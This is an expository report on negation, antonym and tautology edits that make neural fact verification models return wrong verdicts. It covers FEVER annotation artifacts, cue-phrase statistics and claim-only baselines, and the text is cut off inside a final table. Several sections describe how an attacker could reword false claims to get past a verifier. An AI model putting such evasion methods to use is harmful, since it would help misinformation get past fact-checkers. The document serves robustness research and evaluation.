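# Negation and lexical-cue attacks on neural fact verification models

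## Fact verification, its labels and the edits that attack it

Negation and lexical-cue attacks are small changes to the wording of a claim that make a fact verification model return the wrong verdict. Some insert a "not", some replace a word with its opposite, and others add a phrase that keeps the meaning but resembles wording associated with one verdict in the model's training data. Researchers study these edits mainly because they can expose a shortcut, a rule that scores well on data like the training data without doing the intended task.

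A fact verification model, or verifier, takes a claim (the sentence to check) and evidence (the text to check it against) and returns one of three verdicts: SUPPORTS if the evidence supports the claim, REFUTES if the evidence contradicts it, and NOT ENOUGH INFO if the evidence is not enough to decide. The correct label is the verdict that the evidence warrants, and the prediction is the verdict that the verifier returns.

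Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, give an example that this report uses throughout. The claim is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", and the evidence is a Wikipedia sentence describing Bullitt as a 1968 American thriller "directed by Peter Yates and produced by Phillip D'Antoni". The correct label is REFUTES. Almost every word of the claim also occurs in the evidence, including "directed by" and D'Antoni's name, so a verifier that only counted shared words would lean towards SUPPORTS. To choose the correct label for the right reason, a verifier has to match each name to its role.

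### The FEVER dataset

The Bullitt claim comes from the FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification) dataset. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) surveyed 38 attacks on claims and found that most studies test on FEVER or its successor. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) released 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by extracting and altering statements from Wikipedia. Separately, annotators checked each claim against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages and marked the sentences that settled it. Checking about one claim in six requires combining several sentences.

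The labels describe how the evidence bears on a claim, not whether the claim is true. Thorne and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is only one possible source. Annotators had to decide whether the selected sentences alone gave them stronger reason to believe the claim or to disbelieve it. A sentence naming a different person or place could refute a claim if only one answer was possible, as with a place of birth. The REFUTES label for Bullitt follows this reasoning, but it relies on the convention that a film has one director, although a film can have two. The annotators were more cautious about nationality. A sentence calling Shakira a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because people can hold two citizenships.

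Annotators can disagree on such judgements. Five annotators labelled each of 7,506 claims and reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.68 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). When the dataset's creators checked 227 examples, they found four wrong labels.

The three verdicts are unevenly spread in the training data and evenly spread everywhere else:

| Split | SUPPORTS | REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
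|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80,035 | 29,775 | 35,639 |
| Development | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Test | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Reserved for a competition | 6,666 | 6,666 | 6,666 |

The organisers later merged the development and test splits into one development set, which is why papers such as *GEAR* (2019) list 6,666 claims per verdict for both the development and test sets.

A verifier that always answered SUPPORTS would be right on 55% of the training claims but only a third of the test claims, so the balanced test set exposes that shortcut. It does not expose shortcuts based on wording, because a phrase such as "did not" can appear mostly in refuted claims even when the test set has equal numbers of each verdict. Thorne and colleagues kept all claims from one Wikipedia page in the same split, which stops a verifier from reusing facts about a page it trained on. But the same team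 of annotators wrote the claims for every split, so their habits of phrasing appear in both the training and test sets.

### From claim to verdict

In practice, a fact verification system has to find evidence before it can judge a claim. Soleimani, Monz and Worring (2019), in *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification*, describe the usual pipeline for FEVER, in which document retrieval shortlists Wikipedia pages, sentence retrieval picks five sentences from them, and an inference model compares those sentences with the claim. Liu and colleagues describe a longer pipeline for current systems, which begins by deciding which claims deserve checking and ends by writing a justification. Negation and cue attacks are meant to change the verdict, though a reworded claim can also disrupt retrieval.

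Retrieval errors can hide what the inference model does. In the first FEVER baseline, the five retrieved sentences included complete evidence for only 44% of the development claims that required evidence. On the test set, Thorne and colleagues measured 50.91% accuracy for the label alone and 31.87% when the system also had to return the right evidence. The stricter measure, which became known as the FEVER score, counts a prediction as correct only if the label is correct and, unless that label is NOT ENOUGH INFO, the returned sentences include at least one complete set of annotated evidence.

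To study inference by itself, researchers give the model oracle evidence, the sentences that human annotators chose. With this evidence, the baseline's inference model labelled between 81% and 88% of development claims correctly. Accuracy varied with the sentences substituted as evidence for NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which have no annotated evidence. The task is harder when the substitute comes from a related Wikipedia page than when it comes from a random one.

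The inference step closely resembles natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In fact verification, the evidence is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, illustrate entailment with a premise about polled airlines whose costs grew more than expected, and the hypothesis that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Researchers first learned much of what they know about shortcuts in fact verification from NLI, where datasets are larger. But a model trained on one task does not necessarily work well on the other. An inference model trained on the Stanford NLI dataset, which has about 570,000 sentence pairs, got only 38.54% of FEVER's development claims right with oracle evidence, not far above the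 one third expected from guessing.

Four kinds of inference model recur in the experiments:

- Decomposable attention, which Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016), in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, introduced, matches words across the two sentences, compares the matches one at a time and adds up the results, ignoring word order in its basic form.
- ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model of Chen and colleagues, also matches words, but first runs a recurrent network over each sentence in both directions so that the representation of each word reflects its context.
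- NSMN, the Neural Semantic Matching Network, is a modified ESIM that Nie, Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Combining Fact Extraction and Verification with Neural Semantic Matching Networks*, used for all three steps of the pipeline, and with which they won the first FEVER competition.
- BERT-type models are transformers that learn from very large amounts of text before they train on FEVER, and they process the claim and an evidence sentence as one input.

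The newer models score better. On the competition's hidden test set, Soleimani and colleagues reached a FEVER score of 69.66% with BERT, against 64.21% for NSMN. Their model classified each of the five evidence sentences separately. The final verdict was SUPPORTS if any sentence supported the claim, and REFUTES only if at least one refuted it and none supported it. An attacker can therefore get a false claim accepted if the model misclassifies a single sentence as supporting it.

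A misreading of that sort may depend on one word. Parikh and colleagues paired a premise in which a woman closes her eyes as she plays the cello with the hypothesis that her eyes are open. Both versions of decomposable attention predicted entailment, and so did two competing models. In many of the errors that all the models shared, they missed the one critical word that differed between the sentences.

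### What an edit does to the correct label

Negating the Bullitt claim without changing its evidence produces "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence supports the negated claim, so the correct label changes from REFUTES to SUPPORTS, which makes this a label-changing edit. Negating a SUPPORTS claim changes its label to REFUTES, but negating a NOT ENOUGH INFO claim leaves the label unchanged. The Bullitt evidence, for example, does not show whether the film made a profit, so the claim that it did and the claim that it did not are both NOT ENOUGH INFO. Thorne and Vlachos applied their negation rules only to claims labelled SUPPORTS or REFUTES.

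Whether a word swap changes the correct label depends on the words swapped. Replacing "directed" with "produced" changes the label to SUPPORTS, while replacing "movie" with "film" leaves it as REFUTES. "Directed" has no natural opposite, but many words in FEVER claims do. For example, the annotation guidelines include the claim "Water occurs artificially" and a sentence about water occurring in nature that refutes it. If "naturally" replaces "artificially", the same sentence supports the claim.

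Adding a tautology to a claim does not change its truth value. "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni and true is true" is false whenever the original claim is false, so the correct label is still REFUTES and the edit is label-preserving. The added phrase comes from earlier tests of NLI models, and Thorne and Vlachos remark that it is unnatural English. An attacker can also choose a tautology for the words it contains. For example, "and false is not true" adds a "not" to the claim without negating it.

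The table assumes a verifier that correctly answered REFUTES before the edit.

| Edit to the Bullitt claim | Correct response | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Negate it: "is not a movie directed by" | Change to SUPPORTS | Stay at REFUTES, or change to NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Swap "directed" for "produced" | Change to SUPPORTS | Stay at REFUTES, or change to NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Swap "movie" for "film" | Stay at REFUTES | Change to another verdict |
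| Add "and true is true" | Stay at REFUTES | Change to another verdict |

### Two failures under one name

People describe both kinds of failure as "flipping the label", which causes confusion because the negation changes the correct label, while the tautology changes only the model's prediction. The model fails on the negation because its prediction stays the same.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, name the underlying weaknesses. A model is overly stable if it treats two inputs as the same when their meanings differ, and overly sensitive if it treats them as different when their meanings agree. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built this distinction into CheckList, a method for testing language models. Its directional expectation tests use edits that should change the prediction in a known way, and its invariance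 tests use edits that should leave the prediction unchanged.

A model's behavior does not by itself reveal the cause. Jia and Liang attacked question-answering systems by adding a distracting sentence to the passage, which changed the predictions but not the right answer. They diagnosed overstability, although the changed predictions look like oversensitivity, because the systems failed to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one that merely shares words with it.

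A correct change of prediction also does not prove that the verifier used the evidence. A verifier that answers REFUTES whenever a claim contains "not" would get the negated D'Antoni claim wrong. But it would get the negation of "Bullitt is a movie directed by Peter Yates" right without using the evidence, because the evidence supports the original claim and the correct label after negation is REFUTES. A verifier that answers SUPPORTS whenever claim and evidence share enough words would get the negated D'Antoni claim right and the negated Yates claim wrong. An average over both kinds of claim can hide either shortcut, so it matters which label the claims had before the edit.

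CheckList's invariance tests are easy to run because they only compare a model's predictions before and after an edit, so they need no correct labels. But a verifier that was wrong before the edit can pass by staying wrong. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by attacking only claims that the verifier labels correctly before the edit. This left 375 of 400 refuted FEVER claims for a verifier built on the language model Gemma-7B and 331 for one built on BERT.

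### Who makes these edits, and what they need

So far, most of the people making these edits have been testers. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, ran a competition that invited researchers to build verifiers and to attack them. A tester's main difficulty is knowing the correct label after the edit, because a verifier that appears to fail on a mislabelled claim may have answered correctly. In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues inspected samples of edited claims. They judged 89.5% of those from handwritten rules to be grammatical and correctly labelled, compared with 34% of those from an automatic method that substituted words and paraphrased the result.

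Somebody trying to get a false claim past a checker needs a rewording that keeps the falsehood but avoids the REFUTES verdict. Negating the D'Antoni claim would not help, because it makes the claim true. Cen and colleagues formalise this threat and count a rewrite as a success only if it preserves the original false proposition. In the most extreme case they report, where a language model rewrote claims by weakening or dropping details, 78.4% of the rewrites changed the verdict but only 0.27% did so while preserving the falsehood. Label-changing edits can still do harm. A propagandist can negate a true sentence, and a verifier influenced by shared words may well accept "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Peter Yates".

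Neither group needs much access. Liu and colleagues found that most attacks on claims assume a black box, in which the attacker sees at most the verifier's outputs. The attackers in *AtomEval* see only the claim and the evidence, and they get one attempt. Some methods query the verifier repeatedly to learn which rewordings change its verdict, while others need only a dictionary and a paraphrasing model. The handwritten rules required access to the training data to find common claim patterns, but FEVER's training claims are public, so anyone can count the words in them.

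## What word counts show about claims and their verdicts

A few phrases in FEVER's training claims appear with one verdict far more often than chance would predict. The best known is "did not", with 83% of its uses in claims labeled REFUTES, although refuted claims make up only 20% of the training set. Most of these phrases seem to come from the way people wrote the claims.

### How the FEVER annotators altered true claims

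Thorne and colleagues gave each annotator a sentence from Wikipedia and asked for true claims based on it. The annotator then altered those claims in up to six ways, called mutations, spending about a minute on each new claim. The guidelines illustrate the mutations with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". The last column below gives the correct label if the only evidence is that Obama toured the UK, which was then in the EU.

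| Mutation | Example | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | SUPPORTS |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | REFUTES |
| Substitute something similar | Obama visited France | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London | NOT ENOUGH INFO |
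| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU | SUPPORTS |

Only negation reliably produces a refuted claim. A substitution does so when just one answer is possible, but otherwise tends to produce a claim that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. The negated claims were nearly always false because annotators started with true ones. If they had also negated false claims, the same negation words would have appeared in supported claims.

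During trials, most annotators had trouble writing negations that did more than add "not". The researchers responded with more examples and a new interface that showed all six mutations together and highlighted any that contained "not", to discourage its use. The guidelines' own examples don't use the word. In one, Obama "has never been" to the UK, and in a refuted claim elsewhere in the guidelines, *Schindler's List* received "no awards".

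### Local mutual information

To find the phrases that go with each verdict, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, ranked bigrams (pairs of adjacent words) by local mutual information, or LMI. For a phrase w and a label l,

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log( p(l | w) / p(l) )

Here p(w, l) is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are occurrences of w under label l. The term p(l | w) is the share of w's occurrences that fall under l, and p(l) is the label's base rate. The logarithm alone is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It is zero if the phrase and the label are unrelated, and it grows as the phrase becomes more concentrated under the label.

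PMI works badly for ranking because it favours rare phrases. A bigram that occurs once in the whole training set, in a refuted claim, has p(REFUTES | w) = 1. With a base rate of 0.205 and natural logarithms, its PMI is 1.58, higher than the 1.40 of "did not". A ranking by PMI would therefore start with many phrases that occur only once, many of them fragments of names. Multiplying PMI by p(w, l) moves these phrases to the bottom.

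REFUTES covers 29,775 of the 145,449 training claims, a base rate of 0.205. For "did not", dividing 0.83 by this base rate gives about 4.05, whose logarithm is 1.40. Schuster and colleagues report an LMI of 1478 millionths, or 0.001478. Dividing that by 1.40 gives p(w, l) ≈ 0.00106, so roughly one in every 950 bigrams in the training claims is a "did not" in a refuted claim. FEVER claims average 9.4 words, so this comes to something like a thousand refuted claims, a few per cent of all those refuted.

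LMI has the opposite weakness to PMI, since a very common phrase can rank high even if it is only mildly associated with a verdict. "To be" has a higher LMI for REFUTES than "unable to" (438 against 369), although only half of its occurrences are in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". It therefore makes sense to read the two measures together.

### The phrases that go with each verdict

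These are the ten bigrams with the highest LMI for REFUTES in the training set, along with their figures for the development set. The REFUTES share is p(REFUTES | w) as a percentage, and LMI is in millionths.

| Bigram | REFUTES share, training | REFUTES share, development | LMI, training | LMI, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 83% | 90% | 1478 | 1038 |
| yet to | 90% | 96% | 721 | 743 |
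| does not | 78% | 68% | 680 | 243 |
| refused to | 87% | 97% | 638 | 679 |
| failed to | 88% | 96% | 613 | 220 |
| only ever | 86% | 82% | 526 | 350 |
| incapable being | 89% | 96% | 511 | 732 |
| to be | 50% | 65% | 438 | 454 |
| unable to | 88% | 95% | 369 | 346 |
| not have | 78% | 92% | 352 | 211 |

Only three of the ten contain "not". Most of the others are common ways of denying something without it, and several are more skewed than "did not". This would be expected if annotators followed the interface's guidance to avoid "not" and settled on a few replacements, but only a count from before the redesign could confirm it.

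Eight of the ten percentages are higher in the development set, which makes the cues look stronger there. For "did not", at least, the difference comes from the class balance. The base rate of REFUTES is 0.205 in training and 0.333 in the development set, which is balanced. In their slides, Schuster and colleagues give all three training shares for "did not": 11% SUPPORTS, 83% REFUTES and 6% NOT ENOUGH INFO. Dividing each share by its label's training base rate and rescaling to 100% predicts about 4%, 90% and 5% for a balanced set. The observed shares are 5%, 90% and 5%, so the annotators' habit of using "did not" in refuted claims was the same in both sets. The fall in LMI from 1478 to 1038 also comes from the base rate, because the logarithm drops from 1.40 to 0.99 while p(w, l) barely changes.

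For SUPPORTS, the shift is in the opposite direction because the base rate drops from 55% in training to 33.3% in the development set. "At least one" goes with SUPPORTS 90% of the time in training and 77% in the development set, close to the 79% that the same calculation predicts. Other phrases weaken more than rebalancing explains. "Person who" falls from 90% to 61%, but rebalancing alone would leave it at 77% or above.

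The SUPPORTS phrases are weaker than the REFUTES phrases. The highest LMI is 271, for "united states", and only 64% of that phrase's occurrences are in supported claims, not much above the base rate of 55%. "Stars actor" and "won award" are also in the top ten. The SUPPORTS scores are lower partly because that base rate limits the logarithm in LMI to 0.60, whereas for REFUTES it can reach 1.58. The top phrases for NOT ENOUGH INFO are weaker still, and some are just names. "Wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice" do not occur in the development claims, probably because FEVER's splits share no source pages.

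Schuster and colleagues searched the development set for the 1,000 top-ranked training bigrams for each label. By their count, these bigrams could reveal the label of 34.3% of refuted claims, 32.8% of supported claims and 16.2% of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. Most claims therefore contain none of the top-ranked bigrams for their own label.

Park, Min and colleagues (2021), in *FaVIQ*, repeated the count on FEVER and got a different list for REFUTES, headed by "is only", "only a", "incapable of" and "is not". The ranking evidently depends on how the text is prepared. Schuster and colleagues' "incapable being", for instance, looks like "incapable of being" with the "of" removed before counting. But negative and restrictive wording dominates both lists. Park and colleagues also read 30 randomly chosen refuted claims from FEVER. Nine were false because of an explicit negation, such as "Southpaw hasn't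 been released yet", and four because of an antonym, such as a claim that the Athletics lost the 1989 World Series, which they won in a sweep. They could find no likely cause for another six, such as "Mutiny on the Bounty is Dutch". The sample is small, but it suggests that negation accounts for a large minority of refuted claims and antonyms for some of the others.

### Negation words in NLI datasets

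The same pattern had already appeared in natural language inference. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) studied the Stanford dataset SNLI and its successor MultiNLI, which has more varied genres. For each premise in both datasets, crowd workers wrote one hypothesis that the premise entails, one that it contradicts and one that might or might not be true. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction reads "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

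Gururangan and colleagues ranked single words by PMI and dealt with rare words by adding 100 to every count. A word seen once, in a contradiction, is then counted 101 times under contradiction and 100 times under each other label, so its PMI is close to zero. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs described in SNLI's premises show dogs. Entailed hypotheses often contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", while neutral ones often added a reason or a purpose.

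Some of these habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's guidelines gave workers the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as an example of entailment, and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the top five words for entailment.

A word can strongly predict contradiction and still be rare. None of the top five contradiction words occurs in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, but only 3.3% of contradictions have a negation. Entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are also rare, making up just 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in the MultiNLI training data that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses. Such data contains few examples that would teach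 a model not to treat negation as contradiction.

A comparison of lay and expert writers in *IndoNLI* (2021), an Indonesian dataset, supports the idea that the cue comes from the writers and their instructions. In the lay writers' hypotheses, the three words most associated with contradiction were all negations. In the experts' hypotheses, which were written under a different protocol, only one of the top three was a negation. Because the writers and the protocol both differed, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

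### How later datasets handle negation

Gururangan and colleagues explain why removing examples whose wording reveals their label can backfire. If one removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it becomes a cue for those labels. They suggested balancing such words across the labels instead. Later dataset builders have tried writing negations with fewer telltale words or spreading negation across true and false claims.

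Jiang, Bordia and colleagues (2020) took the first course in *HOVER*, whose claims require evidence from up to four Wikipedia articles. Citing the FEVER findings, they kept only a subset of the negated claims, chosen so that 60% had no explicit negation word. They also had BERT suggest some of the word substitutions, because human annotators kept returning to a small vocabulary. A classifier that saw only the claims still reached 63.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

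*MEVER* (2026) describes a stricter version for claims about charts in scientific papers. Annotators wrote negations of 300 claims and were told to avoid obvious keywords such as "not". A model that saw only the claim got about 53% right, where guessing would again get 50%.

In *FACTKG*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) used language models to insert negations into both true and false claims. The claims concern facts in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. One true claim, for example, is that AIDA Cruises operated the ship AIDAstella, which Meyer Werft built. Negating either half makes it false. If the claim instead named the wrong shipyard, negating the part about the shipyard would make it true, while negating the part about the operator would leave it false. The label depends on where the "not" goes, so the word's presence alone is a weaker clue to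 the verdict. Negated two-part claims may still lean towards REFUTES, because every negation of a true claim makes it false, while only some negations of a false claim make it true. However, a BERT model without evidence was no more accurate on the negated claims (63.6%) than overall (65.2%).

Balance is easier to achieve with single statements. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) introduces the NegHalu dataset, for which a language model added "not" exactly once to each statement, whether true or false. The researchers kept only cases where the label changed and checked all 1,950 by hand. Adding "not" makes a true statement about Lee Hsien Loong false and a false one about an admiral true, so the word occurs under both labels. This method limits the dataset to one form of negation.

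### When a language model writes the refuted claims

When a language model writes the claims, patterns in their wording come from the model and its prompt instead of from human annotators. For *SciClaimHunt*, Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama model to turn true claims from research papers into "strong negations that are surely false". In one refuted claim, a method called AdaBERT achieves "inferior performance" and "significantly worsening" efficiency. Researchers seldom write that about their own methods, so a verifier could learn to associate such wording with the refuted label without using the paper. They also pair true claims with unrelated papers and label the pairs as refuted, which works against this by putting ordinary, positive wording under the same label. Under FEVER's definitions, though, many of those pairs would be NOT ENOUGH INFO.

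For *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) used a model to write false claims about US Supreme Court rulings. They wanted the claims to sound like plausible legal principles and ruled out simply inserting "not". The model produced long, heavily qualified sentences with many "unless" clauses. These averaged 212 characters, and a verifier could have spotted them by length alone. A second pass through a language model cut the average to 108 characters and removed most of the conditions.

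Machine-written claims can carry fewer cues than human-written ones. *DialFact* (2021), a dataset of claims from conversations, contains both kinds. Phrases such as "did not" and "does not" pointed to REFUTES more strongly in the human-written claims, although their LMI was low overall. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025), a thesis, tests claim-only classifiers on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims with handwritten negations. Classifiers trained on SciFact's own claims did well above chance, while those trained on automatically generated claims came close to chance. The generated claims may have no cues, or they may have different cues that don't help on SciFact. The thesis also acknowledges that the two sets of claims may differ in domain.

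### Claims from questions and real fact-checks

Another way to avoid the problem is to create false claims without negating true ones. Park and colleagues built FaVIQ's 188,000 claims largely from questions that people had typed into Google. Some questions are ambiguous, such as one asking for the year of a film that was shot in 2000 and released in 2001. Matching each year with the right event gives two true claims, and swapping the years gives two false ones with the same vocabulary. FaVIQ's LMI scores are far lower than FEVER's, and its top phrases for the two labels largely overlap. Some phrases still lean toward one label, mostly dates such as "on october".

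In NLI, negation words also no longer stood out among the non-entailments when examples were converted from questions. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) reports this from a word count of examples made from questions about films.

Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, turned about 11,000 yes-or-no search queries into claims. Workers had to keep as much of the original wording as possible, so "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?" became a claim that the two are the same. Four phrases, "the same", "is the", "is a" and "there is", account for a quarter of the instances. They have some of the highest LMI scores because they are frequent, even though they have little connection to either verdict.

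*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a dataset in which the false claims are mistakes that language models made without being asked for falsehoods. The researchers put 85 questions, based on misinformation from Japanese social media, to models drawn from a pool of eleven. They then split the 170 answers into individual claims for human annotators to label.

For claims that professional fact-checkers have examined, the evidence is less direct. On two such datasets, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that a model did better with the claim alone than with the claim and its accompanying text. That text is not proper evidence, which partly explains why adding it did not improve the results. The result shows that the wording of real claims can predict the fact-checker's verdict, but it does not show which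 words are predictive. Topic or style may matter more than negation, and better instructions for annotators will not remove a cue that occurs in real claims.

### What a correlation leaves open

Some correlation between words and labels is expected in any large collection of language, and it does not prove that a verifier relies on it. In the training data, REFUTES is the correct label for 83% of the occurrences of "did not". A verifier that does not use the evidence and predicts REFUTES whenever the phrase appears would therefore differ from a perfectly accurate verifier only on the other 17%.

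Phrase counts can also miss shortcuts. In SNLI, half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, but a list of bigrams would not reveal this cue. Other shortcuts depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses, so a model could use word overlap as a shortcut for predicting entailment.

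Accuracy on FEVER's own development set does little to distinguish the two verifiers. Only about 5% of its "did not" claims are supported, which the LMI figures imply is perhaps ten of the set's 19,998 claims. A verifier could get all of them wrong and lose only about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

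## How well the claim alone predicts the verdict

Word counts find cues one at a time. To measure how well the whole claim predicts its verdict, researchers train a classifier on claims without their evidence. This claim-only classifier is a type of partial-input baseline, and NLI researchers call their version a hypothesis-only classifier. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes four steps for building and testing such a baseline: choosing which part of the input to keep, deleting the rest from the training and test examples, training a new model from scratch, and testing it on the reduced test set.

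The accuracy of a claim-only model has to be compared with the majority-class baseline and with the accuracy of a full model, which receives both the claim and the evidence. The majority-class baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common label, which is 33.3% on FEVER's balanced development set.

### Claim-only accuracy on FEVER

Schuster and colleagues made this comparison on FEVER's development set, using all three labels.

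| Model | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | none | 33.3% |
| Decomposable attention | claim and evidence | 52.1% |
| InferSent, random word vectors | claim | 54.1% |
| InferSent, GloVe word vectors | claim | 57.3% |
| BERT | claim | 61.7% |
| NSMN | claim and evidence | 69.7% |

All three claim-only classifiers did better than the decomposable attention model, which had evidence. BERT came within 8 points of NSMN, the competition winner.

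The 8-point gap probably understates how much evidence helps. The score for decomposable attention is close to what Thorne and colleagues measured when their baseline retrieved its own evidence, and far below what it reached with oracle evidence, so retrieval errors seem to have lowered the scores of the models with evidence. The comparison is also between BERT and an older kind of network. Feng and colleagues used BERT for both sides of the comparison on SNLI, where every example comes with its premise. It scored 88.3% with the premise and 70.1% without it, a gap of 18 points.

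The top-ranked bigrams from the word counts could account for much of the claim-only accuracy. They could identify the labels of about 28% of development claims, averaged over the three verdicts. A classifier that got all of those right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 52%. This estimate is generous because some claims contain bigrams associated with different labels. BERT scores 61.7% from the claim alone, so it must also use other wording or knowledge of the facts.

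### Cue words or world knowledge

Someone who knows that Peter Yates directed *Bullitt* can reject the claim about Phillip D'Antoni without reading any evidence. A claim-only classifier might do the same, and its success would then be weak evidence of cues. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, consider using world knowledge a defensible part of understanding language, although not in the spirit of the task. They are more critical of models that exploit statistical irregularities in a dataset.

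To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, a recurrent network that turns a sentence into a single vector and classifies it. In one version, each word started with its GloVe vector, which reflects the words that appear near it in a very large collection of text and so carries some knowledge of the world. In the other, each word started with a random vector, so the network could learn about words only from FEVER's training claims. Schuster and colleagues did not use BERT for this test because it had already been trained on Wikipedia, the source of FEVER's claims.

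Replacing InferSent's GloVe vectors with random ones reduced accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 57.3% to 54.1%. Schuster and colleagues conjectured that world knowledge was not the main reason claim-only classifiers succeeded. The evidence for this is good for InferSent, which still scored 20.8 points above the majority-class baseline with random vectors. It is weaker for BERT, which scored 7.6 points higher than that version of InferSent. Some of those points may come from facts BERT learned from Wikipedia and some from its being a better network, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

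Even the 3.2 points are an imprecise measure of knowledge. GloVe gives similar vectors to words with similar uses, so a network that has learned to associate "refused to" with REFUTES may respond the same way to "declined to", which would be better use of a cue rather than knowledge. However, random vectors do not remove all knowledge, because a network can still learn from the training claims what sorts of statement are plausible.

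### Earlier results in natural language inference

The FEVER experiment followed similar work on NLI. Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent on only the hypotheses of ten datasets and beat the majority-class baseline on six. They evaluated on test sets, except for MultiNLI, where they used the development set whose genres match the training data.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Majority class |
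|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | People wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | People wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Science questions and answers | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| JOCI | Automatic generation | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SPR | Conversion from another language task | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | Conversion from another language task | 61.1% | 57.5% |

On the other four datasets, the classifier simply gave every example the most common label.

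Gururangan and colleagues obtained similar results with fastText, a much simpler classifier that counts words and bigrams. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. FastText came within two points of a recurrent network on SNLI, so most of the usable signal there seems to come from individual words and short phrases.

The largest gains relative to the baseline were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote each hypothesis to fit a given label. FEVER's annotators worked in a similar way. But human authorship cannot be the only cause, because the SPR hypotheses came from templates, and InferSent still got more of them right without the premise than the best published model did with it (80.6%). Some of the negative examples in FN+ are ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", so a classifier may be able to detect them by their grammar.

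The problem also occurs with specialist subject matter. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that fastText, given only the hypotheses from a clinical dataset, scored 62.6% against a baseline of 33.3%. The dataset's annotators also wrote one hypothesis for each label.

### Later fact-checking datasets

Claim-only accuracy is lower on some datasets released after FEVER. *FEVEROUS* (2021) describes a successor that uses tables as well as text for evidence, and reports that monitoring during annotation found no strong association between words and verdicts. A BERT classifier trained on the claims alone scored 58%, against a majority-class baseline of 56%. The margin is larger for HOVER, at 63.7% against 50%, and there is almost none for MEVER, where the claim-only score is 53%.

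Comparisons of claim-only accuracy depend heavily on the majority-class baseline. The 58% on FEVEROUS is only 2 points above its baseline, while the 61.7% on FEVER is 28 points above. Accuracy can also fail to reveal cues when labels are uneven, because a classifier may learn that a phrase makes a rare label more likely and still do best by predicting the common one.

The verdicts in real fact-checks are often very unevenly distributed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) uses 100 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims, and 66 of them are refuted. A program that always answered "refuted" would therefore score 66%, more than BERT scored from FEVER's claims alone.

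### Language models that may already know the answer

Large language models can judge claims without training on a fact-checking dataset. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, asked five open models to label claims as supported or refuted, first from the claim alone and then with the annotated evidence. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

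| Dataset | Claim alone | Claim and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 53–64% | 61–65% |
| FEVEROUS | 61–64% | 76–82% |
| ClimateFEVER | 72–83% | 79–85% |

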